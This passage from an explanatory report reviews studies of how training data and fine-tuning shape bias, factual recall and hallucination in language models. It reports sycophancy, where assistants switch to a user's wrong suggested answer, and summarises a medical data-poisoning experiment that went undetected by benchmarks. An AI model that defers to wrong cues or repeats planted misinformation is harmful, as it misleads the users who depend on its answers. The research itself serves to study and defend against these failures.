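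The timing makes the explanation more plausible, but this is still a correlation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) found that models' pronoun choices also correlate with the real share of women in American jobs. Construction has few women both in text and on building sites, so a model that matches one will tend to match the other. The model is trained only on text, so it must learn the pattern from text, but word counts can't show whether it does so from pronouns near job titles, from articles that quote employment statistics or from something less direct. Counts also ignore meaning, so "The nurse told him to sit down" adds a man to the tally for nurses even though "him" refers to someone else.

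Word counts in the training text sometimes fail to predict a model's behaviour. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines speech translation systems, which must often choose a masculine or feminine form. Their training data leaned masculine, but none of the systems closely followed the data's pattern for individual terms. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia and Hoyle, 2026), the post-trained OLMo 3 models treated characters as women more often than American employment figures would suggest, except in heavily male jobs. The fine-tuning text had only 7.7% more female than male words, a surplus Gadhia and Hoyle judge too small to explain the effect.

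The amount of text in a language is an even cruder guide to bias than word counts. *StereoTales* (2026) finds no significant correlation between the harmful stereotypes that 23 models produced in ten languages and each language's share of the web. With only ten languages, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation.

### How often a fact appears

The singleton bound concerns facts that appear once, but studies of real corpora cover facts that appear in anywhere from a handful of documents to millions. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. When they removed relevant documents and retrained a model, it did worse on the affected questions, so the evidence for facts is causal as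 well as correlational. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts from memory. Retrieval made accuracy less dependent on how often a fact appeared in the training text.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using a version of OLMo 7B and 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. However, the model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so each probability must be an average over many facts, which hides the exceptions.

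A fact's frequency in the training text describes the overall trend very well, but it is a weak test of whether a model knows that particular fact. For English, the best simple rule was to predict that the model knows a fact if at least 108 documents contain both its subject and its object. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. The best rule for Spanish was right only 60% of the time, probably because the model had learned some of those facts from English text.

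A more recent study combines frequency with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the details matched real publications. They fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where *P* is the number of weights, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Across 16 models from four families, the two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic went with a score about 0.08 higher. Within the Llama family, ten times as many weights went with a score about 0.22 higher.

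This helps explain the invented references that one-off facts couldn't. A paper may appear many times in the training text and still be too rare for a small model to recall reliably among millions of similar titles. The evidence is indirect because *S* comes from a catalogue of publications, not a training corpus. The prompt also required only a list without commentary, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know".

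*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that larger models still fail on rare knowledge. The heating company's assistant will therefore probably be better on popular boilers than on obscure ones when it answers from memory. Frequency in the training text may matter less once the right page is in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) compares an OLMo 3 model's answers about real documents with its answers about copies that use fictitious names. How often the real names appeared in training did not clearly predict the size of the gap between the two (the correlation was −0.10, with an interval that included zero), although an average count of names is a rough measure of exposure.

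### Popular errors and planted ones

False statements that are common in the training text make a model less accurate. For example, turning a thermostat up further doesn't heat a house faster with an ordinary boiler that is either on or off, but many people believe it does. If most web pages on the subject repeat the mistake, a model that predicts web pages well will repeat it too.

Lin, Hilton and Evans built a test of such errors, *TruthfulQA*, in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief or misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are long obsolete, but the result shows why this kind of error differs from failing to recall a rare fact. Larger models learn more myths from the training text as well as more facts. Models can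 also make false health claims more persuasive by adding causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, according to the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*.

Measuring how much false training text it takes to make a model give false answers requires control over the corpus. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of the Pile, a widely used open corpus, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Their supplement shows that they trained their own models, with 1.3 and 4 billion weights, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work took place, describes the team as injecting falsehoods into GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are much larger.

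Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful output by 4.8%, according to a paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that models trained on the altered data also produced more harmful text on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish these models from clean ones. A separate program that checked the output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

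Because the team changed the training text itself, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, but the false articles were all about vaccines, so they made up a far larger share of the training text on that subject. On a subject with few pages, even less false text might be enough. The models were small base models that completed phrases such as the name of a condition followed by "risks", so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the effect would survive a developer's post-training.

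### When an accurate frequency is unfair

A corpus could match the real world perfectly and still lead a model to treat someone unfairly. Suppose that 90% of dietitians are women, 80% of pastors are men, and the two jobs are equally common. If a short biography fits both jobs equally well, a correct calculation gives an 82% chance that the person is a dietitian when the name is a woman's, and an 11% chance when it is a man's.

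A model that guesses a person's occupation from their name will be right 85% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignores the name. But all of its errors will be on male dietitians and female pastors. It will misclassify every one of them because of their names, regardless of what else is in their biographies.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment that removed names and pronouns from biographies, inserted one of 470 first names and asked a model for the person's occupation. The model tended to misidentify the occupation of pastors given strongly feminine names and dietitians given masculine ones.

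The same could happen with the heating company's payment plans. If customers in one postcode really miss more payments, an assistant that has learned the correct rate may turn away a customer there who has never missed one. Correcting the training text won't help that customer, because the rate is already correct. The company would have to stop the assistant from using the postcode, or have it look at the customer's own payment record.

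## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning

A bias in a fine-tuned model can come from the starting model, the fine-tuning data, or both. Experimenters can separate these sources by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

Many of these experiments test what Steed and colleagues named the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that social biases a model absorbs in pretraining carry over through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished system. They also describe a weaker version, in which the pretrained model determines most of the harm. If either version is true, removing bias from the pretrained model should make the finished system noticeably fairer.

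### Removing bias before fine-tuning

The early tests used RoBERTa, a model from 2019 that learned to fill in missing words and is far smaller than current assistants. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned it into two classifiers. One learned to pick a person's occupation from a list of 28, using over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other learned to flag toxic comments, using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

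Before fine-tuning, the researchers checked how strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" or "he", and how negatively it described various social groups. After fine-tuning, they compared how often the occupation classifier recognised an occupation when the original biography used "she" and when it used "he". For the comment classifier, they compared errors across comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

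The researchers then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In one test, they used an algorithm to subtract a gender component from its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. In another, they added random noise to the embeddings. In the most drastic test, they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, so the classifier learned only from the fine-tuning data.

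Debiasing the embeddings hardly changed the occupation classifier's bias. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons who used "he" as surgeons who used "she". At the strongest setting, the gaps between "he" and "she" across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the unaltered model's gaps, where 1 would mean the same relative pattern. When the classifier started from random weights, the correlation was still 0.93, although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. That classifier had no pretraining, so it must have learned the gaps from the biographies.

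A regression across the different versions supported the same conclusion. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of the two recognition rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing RoBERTa's own bias by as much as the algorithm had reduced it for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Pretraining may still contribute to the bias, because if RoBERTa and the biographies carry the same stereotype, removing it from one leaves it in the other. The toxicity experiment is more informative here, because Steed and colleagues also tried fine-tuning without any of the comments that mentioned an identity term. The table shows how closely each version's pattern of bias across the 50 terms correlates with the ordinary classifier's.

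| Starting weights | Full fine-tuning data | Comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source alone reproduced much of the pattern, which disappeared only when both were removed. The pretrained RoBERTa treated the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity even when it was fine-tuned on no examples about gay people. The 0.09 may slightly exaggerate the effect of removing both sources, since the classifier with random weights may have lost the pattern partly because it had learned so little. Even on the full data, it was right only 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence against cleaning up only the pretrained model than against the idea that fine-tuned models inherit bias.

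In an earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found that debiasing could carry over from one round of fine-tuning to the next. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on words that name social groups, and then fine-tuned it on new data without the penalty. They ran the resulting classifier on 77,000 template sentences and added up how far its false-alarm rate for each group term differed from its overall rate, so a lower total means more even treatment.

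The penalty's effect clearly carried over when the two rounds used different halves of one dataset, from the social network Gab. The total was 10.0 with the penalty in the first round and 17.7 without it. The effect was much weaker when the first round used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the second used Gab. The totals were 12.2 with the penalty and 14.0 without, and the first figure varied by about 3.3 between runs. RoBERTa fine-tuned on Gab alone scored 20.0, so most of the improvement in this case seems to have come from the extra training in detecting hate speech. Applying the penalty in the final round lowered the total much further, to 4.2.

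In one test, the two-round method produced more bias than skipping the first round. The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and bias was measured as the difference in performance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The difference was 8.0 points with no first round, 9.3 after a debiased first round, and 10.5 after an ordinary one. Attempts to remove three biases together were unstable, and one combination produced a usable pronoun model in only one of six runs.

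The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Steed and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's embeddings before it had learned any task, whereas Jin and colleagues first retrained the whole model on a task, often one close to its eventual use. This first round of training is more like a developer's post-training than a change to pretraining. For the heating company, this suggests that a developer's fairness training is most likely to last when the company's task resembles the tasks the developer trained the model on.

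### Correcting the company's own data

Steed and colleagues tried to reduce bias by balancing the fine-tuning data, dropping biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". The classifier's gender gaps barely changed, and their correlation with the original gaps was 0.94. Even with equal numbers, biographies of male and female surgeons may emphasise different things, and a pretrained model is good at picking up such differences.

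Balancing the data worked better for images. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, which made gender its most prominent feature. They trained three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness instead. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 new features and measured bias as the difference between the false-alarm rates for women and men.

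The gender-trained network gave a more biased result than all three comparison networks for only four of the 11 features: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Its bias was more likely to persist when the new feature was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to see than the feature. With more data, the choice of starting network stopped making a difference, at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

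In a second experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, both in the fine-tuning data and in the test. MoCo, a popular pretrained network, had a false-alarm rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women after fine-tuning. Raising women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% cut the difference to 27 points without making the network worse at separating faces with bags from faces without. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 5 points but slightly reduced performance. Giving some existing photographs extra weight, an option when more can't be collected, helped less, reducing the difference from 45 points to 34 at the 30% setting.

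Wang and Russakovsky also compared the benefit of better fine-tuning data with that of better pretraining. They fine-tuned networks to recognise household objects from around the world, using 128 photographs, 10% of them from a geographically varied collection. A network pretrained mostly on pictures from richer regions had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, and one pretrained on more varied pictures did so 13.1% of the time. Replacing about 13 of the fine-tuning photographs, which raised the varied share to 20%, brought the first network to 21.7%, a larger gain than switching to the other pretrained network.

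A company should be careful about applying these findings to text, because all the experiments used one design of image network and the researchers expect stereotypes to transfer differently from the simple correlations they studied. Bags under the eyes are either present in a photograph or not, but a stereotype about surgeons can affect the wording of a whole biography. That may be why equalizing the numbers had so little effect in the experiments by Steed and colleagues.

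### The order of the biases and their size

These older systems chose a label from a fixed list. Companies now mostly build on assistants that write text, and often adapt them with only a prompt. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to gender bias when models are adapted this way. They used 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, like "The engineer phoned the receptionist because she was late". For each occupation, they calculated how much more often a model linked it to a male pronoun than to a female one.

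Researchers measured bias in four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families, first from the probabilities each model gave to plain text and then with multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. Asking for fairness made little difference. When the prompt told the smaller Llama model to promote gender equality, its average bias fell from 27.8 to 25.8 percentage points.

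The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. The "pre-trained" models were already assistant versions, and a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. So the experiment shows that an assistant has much the same gender bias in two formats, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from pretraining.

A high correlation also doesn't show whether the bias changed in size. Suppose a model's gap is 60 points towards men for carpenters, 10 points towards men for clerks and 50 points towards women for nurses. If fine-tuning halves all three, the correlation between the old gaps and the new ones is 1. The larger Llama model's average bias similarly fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the format changed to multiple choice, but the correlation was still 0.94.

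The same group's follow-up does include true base models. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared two of them with their assistant versions on the same sentences:

| Model | Average bias, base | Average bias, assistant | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 34.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 0.98 |

Post-training removed about a sixth of Mistral's gender bias and a twentieth of Falcon's, and it barely changed the ranking of occupations. Falcon's bias rose slightly on the ambiguous sentences, where the pronoun could refer to either person. This is direct evidence that a social bias can pass from a base model to an assistant, but it covers only two models, both now old, and one kind of bias. The study's results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on multiple-choice prompts without worked examples are identical in every column. This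 looks like a copying error, but the comparison in the table doesn't rely on those results.

Some other social biases were less stable. When Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment for other characteristics, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Some prompts had a much larger effect than a polite request for fairness. Telling the smaller Llama model that all members of a typically female occupation were men, and that all members of a typically male one were women, changed its correlation from 0.98 to −0.62. Its average bias fell only to 18.1 points, because the opposite stereotype had replaced much of the old one. The same kind of prompt left Falcon's correlation at 0.87, so a company can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

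Two studies from 2026 also find that biases keep their relative order after post-training. Yahia and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of small OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Post-training modestly changed the strength of stereotyped preferences, by amounts that varied with model family and type of bias, but kept their relative order. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that combined a demographic group with an occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but did little to change which groups scored higher. There were exceptions, such as a Gemma 2 assistant that scored lower for white people.

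Fine-tuning can change a model's overall gender balance much more than it changes the ranking of occupations by gender. In Thaler and colleagues' study of occupations, women's share of OLMo's output was lower than their share of the training text before post-training and well above it afterwards, but the rise was far smaller in repair jobs than in the sciences. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that post-training had reversed the bias, even though part of the old stereotype remained in the differences between occupations. The heating company should therefore compare how its assistant treats different groups and jobs rather than rely on a single fairness score.

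### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of the base model and the post-training data on cognitive biases, which comparing one base model with its own assistant can't do. In a method they call cross-tuning, they fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks. They used LoRA and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

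Researchers tested each model for 32 biases, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the element meant to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager deciding what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. One prompt asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether it will be more than 74%. The difference between the answers becomes a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people and zero means no shift.

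Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and these lists were more alike among models that shared a base model than among models that shared instruction data. When grouped by base model, the lists were on average 1.18 apart within a group and 1.33 apart between groups, a difference of 12%. When grouped by instruction data, they were 1.24 and 1.28 apart, a difference of 4%. The silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 when grouped by base model and 0.028 when grouped by instruction data.

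The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but neither separated the models into clear groups. Six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral gave a similar result, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. These had gone through full fine-tuning, so the finding probably isn't a side effect of LoRA. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so "pretraining" in this experiment means everything that came with the starting model.

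The random seed had a large effect on some biases. After training on Tulu-2 with the three seeds, OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A company that fine-tunes a model once and finds such a bias could easily attribute it to the training data when it came from the random seed.

One of the 32 tests measured stereotyping, but it can't be used to determine whether stereotypes are inherited from pretraining, because no average score counted as bias. The averages for the four combinations of model and data ranged from −0.06 to 0.02, and Itzhak and colleagues treat anything within about 0.09 of zero as no bias.

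The base models themselves showed little sign of the cognitive biases either. The paper gives scores before instruction tuning for three tests. Five of the six scores lay between −0.03 and 0.04, and the sixth was 0.09. In the original assistants built from these models, the scores ranged in size from 0.13 to 0.53. One of the three tests measured whether a model judges a logically valid argument by how believable its conclusion is:

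| Starting model | Before | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both models began near zero. Instruction tuning moved OLMo one way and T5 the other, regardless of the dataset. The researchers picked this test because the original assistants had already diverged on it, so it was more likely than most to show a difference. The effect in T5 is also small compared with the original assistant's 0.50. Still, the result shows how a starting model can influence the direction of a bias that it barely displays itself.

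### Following misleading cues

A different kind of bias appears when an irrelevant cue leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. If a customer writes "I think it should be 3 bar", the heating assistant might agree, although it would have given the correct 1.5 bar without the remark. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such cues on base and assistant versions of five models. The cues included a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and arguments, worked examples with wrong or accidental patterns, and a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had chosen the wrong answer.

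Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, and could reply only with a single letter. A case counted as a switch if the model was right without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue suggested when it was present. A case counted as resisted if the model was right both times. The percentages below are switches as a share of switched and resisted cases combined, calculated from the paper's counts.

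| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% |

Gupta and colleagues report that the first four base models switched on 0.2% to 3.9% as many questions as their assistants did. Comparing raw counts exaggerates the contrast, because the base models had far fewer chances to switch. Mistral's base model had 1,437 usable cases and its assistant had 11,290. The difference in rates is still very large, with the base models switching 0.7% to 13% as often as the assistants.

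The test format may explain some of this result. The base models received prompts laid out as a chat, which they had little or no training to follow, and they often failed to give a usable answer. For the misleading argument, OLMo's base model produced no usable cases. If a model can't follow the conversation, it may miss the cue as well as the question. The scoring reduces this problem by counting only questions that the model got right without the cue, but a longer prompt with a cue could still be harder for a base model to use.

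Intermediate versions of OLMo 2 show that the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. When given a cue, the base model switched its answer on 5.3% of the questions it had got right without one. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 57.7%. This stage teaches a model to use what is in the conversation, and following a user's bad suggestion may be a by-product. These results come from one model, and other developers' training recipes could have different effects.

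A base model might contain the tendency without acting on it, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. In the assistants, they took the average activations for prompts that caused a switch and subtracted the average for prompts that didn't. This gave them a direction, and they could score a new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. The direction has some influence on the answer, since shifting an assistant's activations the opposite way corrected 7% to 20% of its switches, while shifting them in a random direction corrected under 5%.

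Most base models switched too rarely for the same calculation. The researchers instead sorted the prompts by whether the matching assistant had switched or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activations differed between the two groups. They measured success by the chance that a prompt from the "switched" group scores higher than one from the "resisted" group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the assistant might have switched on harder questions, they also ran the base models on the prompts without the cues as a control.

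| Cue | Assistant | Base | Base, cue removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

These averages leave out Qwen. In the other four base models, the method found a fairly clear signal of a user's suggestion and almost no signal of the other cues. So for most of these biases, there is little sign of a hidden tendency in the base model. But the method can detect only signals that lie along a single direction at the end of the prompt, so it would miss a more complicated precursor.

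Qwen is an exception, because its base model switched more than twice as often as its assistant. According to Gupta and colleagues, Qwen's developers used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. The base model may have learned assistant habits that way, though the experiment can't confirm it. Ettinger and colleagues also put instructions into Olmo 3's midtraining text. If that practice spreads, more base models may behave like Qwen's, and it will be harder to tell whether a habit began in post-training.

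### Whether the two results conflict

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes the habit of following cues. The measurements behind these conclusions are compatible. Itzhak's team compared finished models with one another to see which had similar patterns of bias, while Gupta's team compared models before and after post-training to see how large the bias was. In the belief scores, for example, bias was nearly absent from the base models and grew during post-training, but it grew differently in OLMo than in T5.

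The biases differ too. Most of Itzhak's tests are about managers' decisions, while Gupta's use exam questions with a distraction added. Anchoring on a number and sticking to a fake earlier answer are related biases, but the two studies share no test, so neither can be used to check the other's results.

Researchers still disagree about what the base model contributes. Itzhak and colleagues describe a latent bias that forms in pretraining and emerges with fine-tuning, but they assume this in their causal diagram and don't observe it directly. Gupta's team looked for something similar in the biases they studied and found very little, except with the user's suggestion. A weaker claim, that base models respond differently to the same instruction data, is enough to explain the cross-tuning results. In that case, the base model would influence the finished product without already containing the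 bias.

The assistants in Gupta and colleagues' experiment had switching rates from 23.6% to 64.7%, but the experiment can't show whether the base models or the developers' fine-tuning recipes caused the spread. Training the Gemma and OLMo base models on each other's instruction data would help settle whether the rates depend on the base model or the data. Gupta and colleagues leave such controlled fine-tuning to future work.

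None of Gupta's seven cues involves a social group, and Itzhak's stereotyping scores were close to zero, so neither study provides much evidence about social bias. That evidence comes from the work on occupations, hate speech and pronouns, where the results look different. Both kinds of study tested the same base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B. Post-training reduced its average gender bias from 40.9 to 34.1 points but raised its rate of switching to a wrong answer from 6.6% to 49.8%. A heating company that builds on this assistant would inherit both faults. Better pretraining might have reduced the gender bias, but the developer would probably have to change its post-training to stop the assistant from agreeing with a customer's wrong guess about the pressure.

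## Experiments on teaching a model new facts

A heating company that fine-tunes an assistant usually wants it to learn something new, such as the fault codes of last year's boiler. Since 2024, several teams have found that this kind of training can damage what the model learned in pretraining. The model learns the new facts but then gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

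Most of this work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", a base model, Google's PaLM 2-M, could already answer. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt, and sorted the questions by the results.

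| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Highly known | Right for all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right for some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. Every training answer came from the same reference data, so any harm would have to come from the facts being new rather than false. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

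The harm depended on how long training lasted. After five to ten epochs (passes through the training set), the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to the test score at that point. After 50 epochs, the model had learned all the examples, and its test score was lower the more unknown ones the set contained. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the earlier point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

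A simple equation described the results fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which is close to the fall that the team observed.

The damage was worse for a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. The damage could also extend to kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded a company when the training covered where places are located. Accuracy on these questions fell by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question in the training set.

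Stopping training early avoids most of this harm, but the model then hasn't learned most of the new facts. Early stopping therefore suits a company that only wants to teach a style of answering, but is little use to one that wants to teach fault codes.

### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a habit of giving answers it had no basis for. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains more specifically how this habit might form. A model with nothing in memory that links a training question to its answer can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess".

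One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C. A second model was trained with answers spread evenly over all four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its answers came closer to an even split over all four as the test questions became less familiar.

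A model can learn to abstain through the same mechanism. When the researchers changed the training answers for unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

Training by reward gave a similar result. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained on those questions. This is direct evidence that scoring rules like those Kalai and colleagues analysed can change a model's behaviour when developers train on them.

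Gekhman and colleagues also took the training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Extra training then no longer reduced accuracy, which stayed at 61.8% of the questions the model chose to answer. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of questions, so wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. Because the new labels also removed the new facts from the training set, this test can't show whether the original damage came from a habit of guessing or from the facts themselves.

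### Learning new facts and losing old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the lost facts. It uses "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so inventing a birthday that the model never knew doesn't count.

Most of their experiments used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on held-out highly known facts of the same kinds. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points and then levelled off. When the team trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed high, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

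The team next tried freezing parts of the model. Language models like this one alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
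|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When the team trained only the attention layers, the model kept its held-out accuracy but didn't learn the new facts. Training smaller groups of weights gave results in between. For example, training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 24.2% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88.3%. In this small model, the drop in accuracy depended more on how much the model learned than on which weights the team trained.

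The main results also held in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced held-out accuracy to about 85% and known-only training kept it at 95% or more. But attention-only training may not work for all models. According to the paper's appendix, training the whole attention block in these two models did not prevent the loss of accuracy, and the team had to limit training to one of the block's weight matrices.

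Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" facts. Even training only on known facts lowered accuracy on weakly known ones, from around 16% to 4 or 5%, well below the 14% that remained after training on the mixed set. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts made the model worse at retrieving hard ones.

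### How self-distillation works

A company that needs the new facts can't solve the problem by blocking them. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model helps to train the later one. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy of it as the "teacher". They then trained the model, now the "student", on known and new facts together, with this loss:

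loss = −log *p*(correct answer) + λ·τ²·KL(teacher ‖ student).

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's. For each token, it multiplies the teacher's probability *t* by log(*t*/*s*), where *s* is the student's probability, and then sums the results. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and τ is the temperature applied to both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

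A student can learn a new fact while staying close to a teacher that gives the correct answer a low probability. Suppose the correct answer to a question is Greece, and the teacher gives Greece 2%, Italy 60% and Spain 38%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes Greece towards 100% and everything else towards zero. If λ and τ are both 1, the combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between that target and the teacher's, which means 51% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 19% for Spain. Greece is now the most likely answer, and the ratio of Italy to Spain stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, and minimizing the loss with those values also gives the correct answer at least half the probability.

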